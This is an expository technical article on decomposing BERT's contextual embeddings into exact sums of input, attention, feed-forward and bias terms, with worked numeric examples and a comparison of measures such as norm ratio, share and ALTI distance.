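# Measuring how much each component contributes to a BERT embedding

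## The encoder and the question being asked

BERT is a neural network that takes in text and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment. These vectors are called embeddings, and they depend on context, so "bank" gets one embedding next to "river" and another next to "loan". BERT is an encoder, which means it represents text for another program to classify, search or tag, and does not continue the text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google described the network in *BERT* (2018) and released its trained weights.

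A token (a word or fragment) starts with one vector, and 24 modules in turn each add a vector of their own, with some rescaling along the way. The finished embedding is therefore a sum. How much each summand contributes to it is partly a matter of arithmetic, but also depends on what "contributes" means. The word has at least three meanings here, and the differences between them become clear once one knows what the modules do.

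BERT comes in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and 110 million parameters; BERT-large has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per token and 340 million parameters. Most of the measurements are of BERT-base. Its released weights have not changed, so a measurement from 2020 still applies.

### One token through BERT-base

Devlin and colleagues use the example sentence "my dog is hairy". The WordPiece tokenizer splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, keeping "hairy" whole but splitting a word like "flightless" in two. The input format adds a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end, plus another separator between the two texts if there are two. BERT therefore receives six tokens for this sentence, and "hairy" is the fifth.

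The starting vector for "hairy" is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word piece itself, one for the fifth position, and one for the segment, meaning the first or second text of the input. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) point out in *How to Dissect a Muppet* that BERT normalizes this sum before the first layer, a step that the original Transformer lacks. The normalized vector then passes through 12 layers, each with an attention module followed by a feed-forward module. Each module forms a sublayer together with the addition and normalization around it, so BERT-base has 24 sublayers. The vector for "hairy" has 768 numbers before and after every sublayer, and this constant width makes the additions possible.

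Attention is the only place where the vectors of different tokens meet. The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer. In BERT-base each attention module has 12 heads working side by side. A head turns every token's vector into three shorter ones of 64 numbers, called the query, the key and the value, each by multiplying with a learned matrix and adding a learned bias. To update "hairy", the head takes the dot product of the query of "hairy" with the key of each of the six tokens, divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the six scores and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights $\alpha$: positive numbers that add up to 1. The head's output at position $t$ is the weighted sum of the values,

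$$\sum_{t'=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. The module then lays the 12 outputs end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, multiplies them by an output matrix $W^O$ and adds a bias.

Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so one can move $W^O$ inside the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a single head's output this way:

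$$y_t = \sum_{t'=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,t'}\, f(x_{t'}), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x$ is the vector entering the module, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value, and $W^O$ is this head's slice of the output matrix. Each head adds only a weighted sum of transformed input vectors. The softmax is nonlinear, but it affects only the weights.

The feed-forward module works on each position separately, with no access to the neighbours:

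$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \phi(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In BERT-base, $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, the function $\phi$ acts on each of them separately, and $W_2$ reduces them to 768 again. The original Transformer used a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. BERT uses a smoother function, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines as $\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

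GELU makes it hard to split an embedding into parts. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) is about −0.16, which add up to 0.68, but GELU(1 − 1) is 0. Passing two parts of a vector through the module separately and adding the outputs therefore doesn't generally give the same result as passing the whole vector through. Mickus and colleagues identify this non-linearity as the only obstacle to breaking the embedding down completely into linear pieces.

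Each module has a residual connection around it, which has no parameters and adds the module's input to its output. In the notation of *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), this is $y = F(x) + x$. The module therefore supplies only a change to the vector, and the old vector for "hairy" is one of the terms added to form the new one.

Last comes layer normalization, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. For a vector $v$ it computes

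$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = g \odot \frac{v - m\vec{1}}{s} + b$$

where $m$ is the mean of the vector's components, $s$ their standard deviation, $\vec{1}$ a vector of ones, and $\odot$ multiplication component by component. The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are learned vectors, the same for every token of every text. The numbers $m$ and $s$, by contrast, come from the vector at hand, so they differ from token to token. With $g$ all ones and $b$ all zeros, the vector (0, 0, 4, 4) has mean 2 and standard deviation 2 and becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). (In practice there is also a tiny constant under the square root that gives $s$, to avoid dividing by zero; *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives $10^{-6}$ as a typical value. It can be ignored here.)

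Ba and colleagues show that multiplying the input of a single case by a constant leaves the output of layer normalization unchanged. Before the gain and bias are applied, a 768-number vector always comes out with length $\sqrt{768}$, about 27.7, whatever its original length. Absolute lengths inside BERT therefore mean little. A module that adds a vector of length 10 makes a large change to a vector of length 5 but a minor one to a vector of length 100.

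### Where the normalization sits

Writing $S$ for either kind of module, the original Transformer computes $\mathrm{LN}(x + S(x))$ in each sublayer, and BERT does the same. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compare this order, Post-LN, with an alternative, Pre-LN, which computes $x + S(\mathrm{LN}(x))$:

```
Post-LN (BERT):  x → module → add x → normalize → next sublayer
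Pre-LN:          x → normalize → module → add x → next sublayer
```

A Pre-LN model also has one extra normalization after its last layer.

Researchers moved from Post-LN to Pre-LN to make training easier. Post-LN models need a warm-up, a phase in which the learning rate starts tiny and climbs. Xiong and colleagues trained a Post-LN model to translate German into English with the common Adam optimizer. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. They traced the problem to large gradients near the output layer at the start of training. Pre-LN models do not have these large gradients and can train without warm-up, and most recent models use Pre-LN.

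A summand's contribution depends on how often it is rescaled after it enters the sum. In a Pre-LN model, a module's output stays unchanged on the residual path until the final normalization. In BERT, every later sublayer rescales everything that came before it. The first attention module's output goes through 24 normalizations on its way to the final embedding, while the last feed-forward module's output goes through only one. Whether this shrinks or enlarges the early summands depends on the values of $g$ and $s$, so it has to be measured.

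### The training task, and probes

BERT learned its weights mainly by filling in blanks. In each training text, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. If they picked "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", they replaced it with a special mask token 80% of the time, replaced it with a random token 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and left it unchanged the remaining 10%. The model then predicted the original token from the final embedding at that position, using a softmax over the whole vocabulary. In a second task, it used the embedding of the classification token to distinguish pairs of consecutive passages from random pairs.

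The 80/10/10 split affects what one should expect to find in an embedding. Devlin and colleagues left some chosen words in place to bias the embedding towards the actual word. Because nothing in the input marks which unmasked tokens will count towards the training loss, training favours a useful vector at every position. To do well on this task, an embedding has to draw on the surrounding words, which are the only evidence at a masked position, and it also helps to retain information about the input word. Both sources should therefore probably appear in the sum.

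To find out what information a vector contains, researchers often use a probe. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) defines a probe as a classifier that takes a trained model's internal vectors as input and predicts some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech. The model's weights stay frozen while the classifier is trained. If the classifier predicts well on new examples, the property can be recovered from the vectors.

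Probe scores need a baseline, because probes do surprisingly well even on vectors from networks with random weights, and a powerful probe can memorize its training data. Belinkov reviews one check, devised by Hewitt and Liang, which trains the same probe on randomized labels that it can learn only by memorizing, then subtracts that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones.

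A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting vectors.

### From attention weights to vectors

Early attempts to measure what matters inside BERT mostly used the attention weights, which are already numbers between 0 and 1 and seem to show which tokens count. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the weights of all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the total weight fell on the separator token. If attention weight measured contribution, these layers would mostly be collecting information from a delimiter. But Clark and colleagues also computed how sensitive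 the training loss is to the attention weights, and from layer 5 on, its sensitivity to attention on the separator was very small. They suggested that a head puts its weight there when its function does not apply to the input. Many other studies left the special tokens out, a choice that *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) questions because those tokens may matter when the model runs.

In the formula for a head, a token adds $\alpha f(x)$, so its contribution depends on the length of the vector $f(x)$ as well as the weight $\alpha$. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.3, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 6 adds one of length 1.2, four times as long. Kobayashi and colleagues made this argument and found that the transformed vectors of BERT's heavily weighted separator tokens are indeed short. Attention weights also don't describe what the feed-forward modules,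 the biases and the starting vector add to the embedding. All these contributions, including those from attention, are vectors of 768 numbers, so they can be compared once the final embedding is written as their exact sum.

### Three meanings of "contributes"

Suppose an embedding had only two dimensions and was (4, 0), the sum of (3, 4) from one module and (1, −4) from a later one.

Measured by length, the two modules look nearly equal, since their summands have lengths 5 and about 4.1. Both summands are longer than their sum, which has length 4.

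Contribution can also be measured by how far each summand extends in the direction of the sum. The sum is 4 units long, of which the earlier module supplied 3 and the later one 1. By this measure, the earlier module contributed three quarters of the sum's length, and the 4 and −4 in the other component don't count because they cancel.

Neither number measures whether later computation relies on the summand, which is what most people mean when they ask what a part of a network contributes. In the example, a module between the two would have received the 4 before the later module removed it, and may have depended on it. Conversely, a very long summand can have no effect on a head's query. The query matrix turns 768 numbers into 64, so a vector can change within a space of at least 704 dimensions without changing the query, and the summand may lie in that space. A short summand can change a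 prediction if the matrix applied to it has large entries in the right places.

Mickus and colleagues offer a reason to think that size is informative. If a module's output is always negligible, training has set its parameters so that it has minimal influence on what follows. This is plausible for outputs close to zero, but it doesn't guarantee that a large summand has much influence.

A summand's length and direction can be computed from the weights and a text, but measuring reliance on it requires an experiment, such as training a probe on that summand alone or removing it and checking whether BERT still predicts the masked word. These experiments need care because the summands are not independent. The standard deviation in each normalization depends on all the vectors that came before. Deleting a module's vector from the finished sum therefore differs from running BERT without the module,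 which would change the input to every later module.

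## Writing the final embedding as an exact sum

Residual connections only add vectors, so without layer normalization the final embedding would be the starting vector plus the outputs of the 24 modules. Normalization complicates this because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum. Mickus and colleagues therefore take the embedding apart after BERT has computed it, when the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of every normalization are known. They can then divide each summand by $s$ and multiply it by a fixed gain separately, and the mean and the learned bias become extra summands.

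### One layer written out

Let $x$ be the vector that enters a layer, $S_1$ the output of its attention module and $S_2$ the output of its feed-forward module. Write $G = g/s$ for the gain of a normalization divided by its observed standard deviation, which is a vector of 768 numbers. After the attention sublayer, the token's vector is

$$y_1 = G_1 \odot S_1 + G_1 \odot x - m_1 G_1 + b_1$$

This is the definition of layer normalization with the brackets multiplied out. The feed-forward sublayer adds $S_2$ to $y_1$ and normalizes again:

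$$y_2 = G_2 \odot S_2 + G_2 \odot y_1 - m_2 G_2 + b_2$$

$S_2$ is a complicated function of $y_1$, but here it is just the vector that the module happened to output. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$y_2 = G_2 \odot S_2 + G_1 \odot G_2 \odot S_1 + G_1 \odot G_2 \odot x + \left(G_2 \odot b_1 + b_2 - m_1\, G_1 \odot G_2 - m_2 G_2\right)$$

So the normalization in a module's own sublayer multiplies the module's output by one factor, and each later normalization multiplies it by another. A normalization's factor doesn't apply to its own learned bias, because BERT adds the bias after the scaling. The next layer multiplies every term on the right-hand side by $G_3 \odot G_4$ and adds its own terms, and each later layer does the same with its own factors.

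### The four terms

BERT-base has 25 normalizations, counting the extra one before the first layer. Give that one the number 0. Layer $l$ then has normalization $2l-1$ after its attention module and normalization $2l$ after its feed-forward module. For one token, define the cumulative scaling from normalization $\lambda$ to the end as

$$D_\lambda = G_\lambda \odot G_{\lambda+1} \odot \dots \odot G_{24} = \frac{g_\lambda \odot g_{\lambda+1} \odot \dots \odot g_{24}}{s_\lambda\, s_{\lambda+1} \cdots s_{24}}$$

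and let $D_{25}$ be a vector of ones. The final embedding is $e = i + h + f + c$, where the four letters stand for the input, attention, feed-forward and bias terms.

The input term is the starting vector $x_0$, which is the sum of the word, position and segment vectors, after all 25 scalings:

$$i = D_0 \odot x_0$$

Mickus and colleagues start the index of this product at 1 because their formula describes the original Transformer. They add in a footnote that BERT's extra normalization can be included as index 0.

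The attention term collects the outputs of the 12 attention modules without their biases:

$$h = \sum_{l=1}^{12} D_{2l-1} \odot \tilde h_l, \qquad \tilde h_l = \sum_{k=1}^{12} \sum_{t'=1}^{n} \alpha_{l,k,t,t'}\; x_{l,t'}\, W^V_{l,k} W^O_{l,k}$$

Here $k$ indexes the heads, $x_{l,t'}$ is the input vector to layer $l$ at position $t'$, and $W^O_{l,k}$ is the slice of the output matrix for head $k$.

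The feed-forward term has the same form. With $x'_l$ for the vector that enters the feed-forward module of layer $l$,

$$f = \sum_{l=1}^{12} D_{2l} \odot \tilde f_l, \qquad \tilde f_l = \phi(x'_l W_1 + b_1)\, W_2$$

The feed-forward term $\tilde f_l$ excludes only the output bias. The inner bias $b_1$ stays in because it acts inside the GELU, where it can't be separated from the rest.

Everything else goes into the bias term:

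$$c = \sum_{\lambda=0}^{24} \left( D_{\lambda+1} \odot b^{\mathrm{LN}}_\lambda - m_\lambda D_\lambda \right) + \sum_{l=1}^{12} D_{2l-1} \odot b^{\mathrm{att}}_l + \sum_{l=1}^{12} D_{2l} \odot b^{\mathrm{FF}}_l$$

The first sum holds the learned biases and the mean shifts of the normalizations, and $b^{\mathrm{FF}}_l$ is the output bias of a feed-forward module. The attention bias $b^{\mathrm{att}}_l$ has two parts, the module's output bias and the value biases of its 12 heads after multiplication by the output matrix. One can pull the value biases out of the attention sum because the attention weights of a head add up to 1:

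$$\sum_{t'} \alpha_{t,t'}\left(x_{t'}W^V + b^V\right) = \sum_{t'} \alpha_{t,t'}\, x_{t'}W^V + b^V$$

The head adds exactly one copy of its value bias, however it distributes its attention. The query and key biases do not appear in any of the four terms because they can affect the output only through the attention weights.

The numerator of $D_\lambda$ contains only learned gains, so it is the same for every token of every text, and the denominator is a single number per token. For a given module, the scaling therefore distorts the outputs at all positions in the same way and differs between positions only in overall size. The "bias term" varies with the text, despite its name. The learned biases in it are constant, but their denominators and the mean shifts $m_\lambda$ depend on the text. Mickus and colleagues describe these offsets as a side effect of the architecture and don't expect them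 to carry meaning.

The derivation also works for models other than BERT. *Why bother with geometry?* (Mickus and Vázquez, 2023) applies it to translation decoders, which have a second attention module in each layer that reads the source sentence. The resulting sum has five terms, including one for each of the two kinds of attention.

### An example with four numbers

A small example uses a network with one layer and vectors of four numbers. It sets all gains to 1 and all biases to 0, and omits the extra normalization. The token enters as (3, 1, −1, −3), and the attention module outputs (−1, 1, −1, 1).

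The residual connection adds these to give (2, 2, −2, −2), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Normalization turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). The feed-forward module outputs (1, −3, 3, −1), and the second residual connection adds this to its input to give (2, −2, 2, −2), again with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Normalizing this gives the final embedding, (1, −1, 1, −1).

The input and the attention output each go through both normalizations, which divide them by 2 × 2 = 4. The feed-forward output goes through only the second, which divides it by 2.

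| Term | Vector before scaling | Divided by | Term in the final embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1, −1, −3) | 4 | (0.75, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75) |
| Attention | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 4 | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) |
| Feed-forward | (1, −3, 3, −1) | 2 | (0.5, −1.5, 1.5, −0.5) |
| Bias | (0, 0, 0, 0) | – | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

The input vector and the feed-forward output have the same length before scaling, since each consists of two 3s and two 1s, ignoring signs. The feed-forward term is twice as long in the final embedding only because the input vector went through one more normalization, which halved it. In BERT, the standard deviations are not all 2 and the gains are not 1, so a normalization can either lengthen or shorten a term.

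### Splitting the terms further

The four terms are sums over layers, so one can stop at any level of detail. The input term divides into a word, a position and a segment vector, each multiplied by $D_0$. The feed-forward term divides into 12 vectors, one per layer. The attention term divides by layer, head and position. For "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the attention term is a sum of 12 × 12 × 6 = 864 vectors, and the one that head 3 of layer 5 adds from "dog" is

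$$D_9 \odot \left(\alpha\; x_{5,\mathrm{dog}}\, W^V_{5,3} W^O_{5,3}\right)$$

The summand labelled "dog" comes from the position of "dog" and only partly from the word, because by layer 5 four attention modules have already mixed the neighbours into the vector at that position. The sum groups vectors by the module that produced them, so it is a sublayer-wise decomposition. Tracing everything back to the input words requires a token-wise decomposition, which also has to split the feed-forward outputs, and the GELU prevents an exact split.

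Mickus and colleagues call the attention weights, means and standard deviations "scalar corrections". BERT's learned parameters alone don't determine these values, so one needs a forward pass on an actual text to write down the sum.

### Computing the terms for a real sentence

One runs BERT on the text with dropout (the random zeroing of numbers during training) switched off, and records:

- the starting vector $x_0$, before the extra normalization
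- the output of each of the 24 modules, before the residual addition
- the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ in each of the 25 normalizations
- for a split by head, also the attention weights and the vectors entering each attention module

The gains and biases come from the released weights. Subtracting $b^{\mathrm{att}}_l$ or $b^{\mathrm{FF}}_l$ from a recorded module output gives $\tilde h_l$ or $\tilde f_l$.

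It is easier to carry four running vectors through the network than to evaluate the four formulas directly. Mickus and Vázquez use this approach in the recursion for their token-wise terms. In the scheme below, for the current normalization, `G` is the gain divided by the standard deviation, `m` is the mean and `b` is the learned bias. `out` is the module's output without its bias, and `bias` is that bias.

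```
start:         i = G*x0    h = 0            f = 0            c = b - G*m
attention:     i = G*i     h = G*(h + out)  f = G*f          c = G*(c + bias - m) + b
feed-forward:  i = G*i     h = G*h          f = G*(f + out)  c = G*(c + bias - m) + b
```

After the start line, the attention and feed-forward lines alternate 12 times. The sum `i + h + f + c` equals BERT's actual vector after every sublayer, so the same run also decomposes all the intermediate embeddings.

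This equality can also be used to test the implementation. Mickus and colleagues compared their rebuilt embeddings with the real ones, component by component, and found them equal to within $\pm 10^{-7}$. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so rounding would produce a difference of about this size. If a test fails, comparing the two after each sublayer shows where they first differ.

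A common cause of failure is computing the standard deviation with the wrong divisor. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the definition, which averages the squared deviations over all $d$ components, but some software divides by $d-1$ by default. With 768 components, this makes each standard deviation too large by a factor of only 1.00065, but over 25 normalizations it makes the input term about 1.6% too small, far outside the tolerance.

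However, the test checks only the total, so it can't detect a vector that has ended up in the wrong term. For example, leaving the output biases in the feed-forward term and out of the bias term makes both terms wrong but doesn't change the sum.

### Indexing errors in the published appendices

The formulas in the paper's main text match the derivation above, apart from the extra normalization, but two formulas in the appendices of the published version don't, so it is better to implement the sum from the main text.

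Appendix B rewrites the bias term as a combination of constant vectors, but it multiplies a module's output bias by $D_{\lambda+1}$, the factor for the normalization's learned bias. The module's output bias is added before normalization $\lambda$, which scales it too, so the correct factor is $D_\lambda$. The mean shift needs the same correction. In the four-number example, where each standard deviation is 2, Appendix B's version would make every module bias and every mean shift twice as large as it should be. Mickus and Vázquez's restatement supports the correction, since it passes each module's bias through the normalization of its own sublayer.

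The last formula in Appendix A has the opposite error. It starts the product for a feed-forward output bias one step too early, at the layer's attention normalization. The upper limits of its products are also inconsistent, differing by one layer.

These look like mistakes in the write-up, because a program that followed either formula would not have rebuilt the embeddings to seven decimal places. Appendix B bounds the number of dimensions that the bias term can span. For BERT-base, the bound of 50 still holds after the correction, because each normalization's learned bias can be paired with the next module's output bias, which carries the same factor.

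### Where the means and value biases go

The terms of an exact sum can be grouped in more than one way, and published work differs in how it groups them. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) decomposes the output of a single attention sublayer and makes the opposite choice from Mickus and colleagues on both the means and the value biases.

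Start with the means. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so instead of subtracting one overall mean, one can subtract from each summand its own. For a normalization whose input is $y = \sum_j y_j$, Kobayashi and colleagues write

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g \odot \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} + b$$

The standard deviation is still computed from the whole sum. In this version, no mean shifts are left over to add to the bias term.

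In the four-number example, both versions give the same terms because every vector has mean 0. Adding 2 to each component of the attention output makes it (1, 3, 1, 3). The first addition then gives (4, 4, 0, 0), with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Normalization still produces (1, 1, −1, −1), so nothing later in the network changes. If we put the mean shifts in the bias term, the attention term becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75), more than twice as long as before, and the bias term becomes −0.5 in every component. If we instead subtract each summand's own mean from it, the attention term is still (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) and the bias term is still zero.

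To switch conventions in the running computation, one drops the separate `m` and instead subtracts the mean of each of the four vectors from that vector just before multiplying by `G`. The compact formulas then no longer hold. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* shows that subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the matrix $I - \frac{1}{d}\vec{1}^{\top}\vec{1}$. Because this matrix isn't diagonal, the order of the steps matters, and one can't collapse the later normalizations into a single vector $D_\lambda$.

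The other choice is where to put the value biases. Mickus and colleagues put them in the bias term. Kobayashi and colleagues leave them with the tokens, so that position $t'$ contributes $\alpha\,(x_{t'}W^V + b^V)W^O$. For the attention term as a whole, the difference is one constant vector per layer, apart from scaling, but it can matter a good deal when comparing tokens. Suppose a token's transformed vector is (1, 0) without the value bias, and the value bias adds (−1, 0.1). The token then contributes (0, 0.1) per unit of attention with the bias included, and a vector ten times as long without it.

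A reasonable way to compare the two groupings is to check whether their terms change when one rewrites the weights without changing what the network computes. One such rewrite adds the same number to all components of a module's output, which the next normalization removes. This changes the terms of Mickus and colleagues, but would not change terms that each have their own mean subtracted. Another rewrite adds a vector to a head's value bias and subtracts the matching amount from the module's output bias, which leaves the total the same for every text. This changes the token contributions of Kobayashi and colleagues, but not the terms of Mickus and colleagues. Each paper's grouping is therefore unaffected by only one of the two rewrites. A sum that subtracts each term's own mean and keeps the value biases in the bias term would be unaffected by both.

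To compare results with the published measurements of BERT's four terms, one has to group the summands as Mickus and colleagues did. A figure for the bias term is especially hard to interpret unless one states whether it includes the mean shifts.

### Exact terms are not independent terms

The sum is exact for the embedding that BERT produced, but one can't necessarily change one term and leave the others as they are, because every scaling factor depends on the size of what came before it. Mickus and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their decomposition.

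Suppose the feed-forward module in the four-number example had output twice as much, (2, −6, 6, −2). The second addition would give (3, −5, 5, −3), whose standard deviation is about 4.12 instead of 2. The feed-forward term would become roughly (0.49, −1.46, 1.46, −0.49), slightly shorter than before. The other terms would shrink to about half their former length. The input term, for example, would become (0.36, 0.12, −0.12, −0.36), although the input is unchanged. Each standard deviation depends only on vectors already in the sum, but an early term also goes through all the later normalizations, so its final size depends on modules that ran after it.

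Deleting a module's term from the finished sum also gives a different result from running the model without that module. In the example, deleting the attention term leaves (1.25, −1.25, 1.25, −1.25). Running the example without the attention output, while keeping the feed-forward output fixed, changes the standard deviations to $\sqrt{5}$ and $\sqrt{6}$ and gives an embedding of about (0.96, −1.04, 1.04, −0.96). The gap could be larger in the real network, because the outputs of the later modules would change too.

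Because of this dependence, some researchers would not call such a split exact. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) uses the same algebra to divide the output of a model's first layer normalization into a token part, a position part and a bias part, removing the mean from each. It describes the result as approximate because the token and position vectors still share one standard deviation. The three parts add up to the output exactly, but treating the token part as a function of the token alone is approximate, because its size changes when the token moves to another position.

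Mickus and colleagues also cite evidence that the modules are somewhat independent in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that Transformer layers commute to some degree, so one can swap some of them, and Pfeiffer and colleagues showed that one can insert extra computation between sublayers. Mickus and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to characterize a sublayer by what it adds to the total. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model can keep working after such a change even if the sizes of all its terms have shifted.

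## Turning each term into a number

To compare the four terms of an embedding, we have to reduce each vector to a single number. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which term appears to matter most.

### Length, direction and share

Mickus and Vázquez use two measures together. For a term $z$ of an embedding $e$, these are the norm ratio and the cosine:

$$\mathrm{nr}(z) = \frac{\|z\|}{\|e\|}, \qquad \cos(z, e) = \frac{z \cdot e}{\|z\|\,\|e\|}$$

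The norm ratio compares lengths and ignores direction. The cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares directions and doesn't change if a term is made ten times shorter.

Mickus and colleagues wanted one number that depends on both size and direction. They chose the dot product of the term with the embedding, divided by the embedding's squared length. This is the term's share:

$$\mu(z) = \frac{z \cdot e}{\|e\|^2} = \frac{\|z\|}{\|e\|} \cdot \frac{z \cdot e}{\|z\|\,\|e\|} = \mathrm{nr}(z)\,\cos(z, e)$$

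A term's share is how far it extends in the direction of the embedding, as a fraction of the embedding's length. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the shares were three quarters and one quarter.

The shares of all terms add up to 1 because the dot product distributes over addition:

$$\sum_j \mu(z_j) = \frac{\left(\sum_j z_j\right) \cdot e}{\|e\|^2} = \frac{e \cdot e}{\|e\|^2} = 1$$

The proof requires only that the terms add up to $e$. It therefore holds for the four terms, the outputs of single modules, and the vectors that each head adds from each position. A group's share is the sum of its members' shares, so splitting a term further does not change its total share.

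Another option is to divide each term's length by the summed lengths of all terms, $\|z_j\| / \sum_k \|z_k\|$. These fractions also add up to 1 and are never negative. The context-mixing ratio is a fraction of this kind with only two vectors, one for what comes from other tokens and one for what comes from the token itself.

In the four-number example from the previous section, the final embedding is (1, −1, 1, −1), with length 2 and squared length 4. The input term is (0.75, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75). Its dot product with the embedding is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so its share is 1/4. The same calculation for the other terms gives:

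| Term | Length | Norm ratio | Cosine | Share | Fraction of summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Attention | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| Feed-forward | 2.24 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The attention term has the most extreme cosine even though it is the shortest term apart from the zero bias, so cosine alone is a poor measure of how much a term contributes.

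### Negative shares and cancellation

A negative share means the term points away from the final embedding, so the other terms have to outweigh it. In the example, the attention term points exactly opposite to the embedding, so deleting it made the sum longer.

A term's share compares it with the end result, so the share can change sign at a later sublayer even though the module's output stays the same. In the example, the attention term's share was exactly 0 right after the attention sublayer, when the vector was (1, 1, −1, −1). It became negative only when the feed-forward module then added a vector that pointed largely the other way. A negative share therefore doesn't mean that the module did something harmful, or even that it did the cancelling.

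Multiplying out the dot product shows where the negative number comes from:

$$\mu(z_j) = \frac{\|z_j\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} z_j \cdot z_k}{\|e\|^2}$$

The numerator for the attention term is −1: 0.25 from its own squared length, −0.25 from its overlap with the input term and −1 from its overlap with the feed-forward term. A term's share therefore depends on all the other terms. When two terms overlap or oppose each other, each gets half of their joint effect on the embedding's squared length. This even split is a convention that the arithmetic doesn't require.

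Lengths hide this kind of cancellation. Suppose one module adds (100, 0) and another adds (−99, 0), giving (1, 0). Their lengths are 50.3% and 49.7% of the summed lengths, so they appear to contribute almost equally. Their shares, 100 and −99, make the near-cancellation obvious, but they are hard to interpret as proportions here, and a small change in either vector would change them a lot.

Shares also don't show cancellation at right angles to the embedding. In the example, the input term is a quarter of the embedding plus (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the feed-forward term is the whole embedding minus that same vector. These sideways parts each have length 1, half the length of the embedding, but they don't affect either share. They do affect the norm ratio, whose square is the squared share plus the square of the sideways part's length relative to the embedding. For the input term, 0.56²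 is about 0.25² + 0.5².

The sum of all norm ratios is a quick check for both kinds of cancellation. It equals 1 if all terms point in the same direction and is otherwise larger. In the example it is 1.93, so the lengths of the terms add up to almost twice the length of the vector they produce.

### Measuring by distance

One can also ask how close each term comes to the whole. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, propose this for the vectors that different tokens contribute to one attention block. Their method is called ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. In the notation used here, the contribution of $z_j$ is

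$$c_j = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \|e\|_1 - \|e - z_j\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|e\|_1 - \|e - z_k\|_1\right)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. A term that equals the whole is at distance 0 and gets the highest possible score. A term at least as far from $e$ as the zero vector is gets nothing.

In the four-number example, the embedding has L1 norm 4. The input, attention and feed-forward terms are at distances 3, 5 and 2 from it. Subtracting these from 4 gives 1, −1 and 2, and the cut-off turns −1 into 0. Dividing each result by their sum, 3, gives contributions of 1/3, 0 and 2/3.

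Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for not using each vector's length (its L2 norm). First, length doesn't measure direction, and the vectors that tokens contribute point in much more varied directions than the embeddings do. Second, the L2 norm, unlike the L1 norm, squares each component, so a few coordinates with extreme values can dominate it.

They tested the measure on BERT models trained to classify text as positive or negative. For each text, they multiplied the contributions through all layers to rank the input tokens, removed the top-ranked tokens, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall suggests a better ranking. On short film-review sentences, the average fall was 0.134 with lengths, 0.300 with L2 distances and 0.317 with L1 distances. On long film reviews, it was 0.148, 0.286 and 0.308. Most of the gain on BERT thus came from replacing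 length with distance, and switching from L2 to L1 added little. The switch made more difference on RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and a revised training procedure, where the fall on long reviews rose from 0.203 with L2 distances to 0.266 with L1 distances.

This is good evidence against ranking tokens by length alone. It is weaker evidence for using distance, because the comparison left out the share, which also depends on direction. The test also covered only tokens, so it doesn't directly show which measure is best for comparing attention with feed-forward modules.

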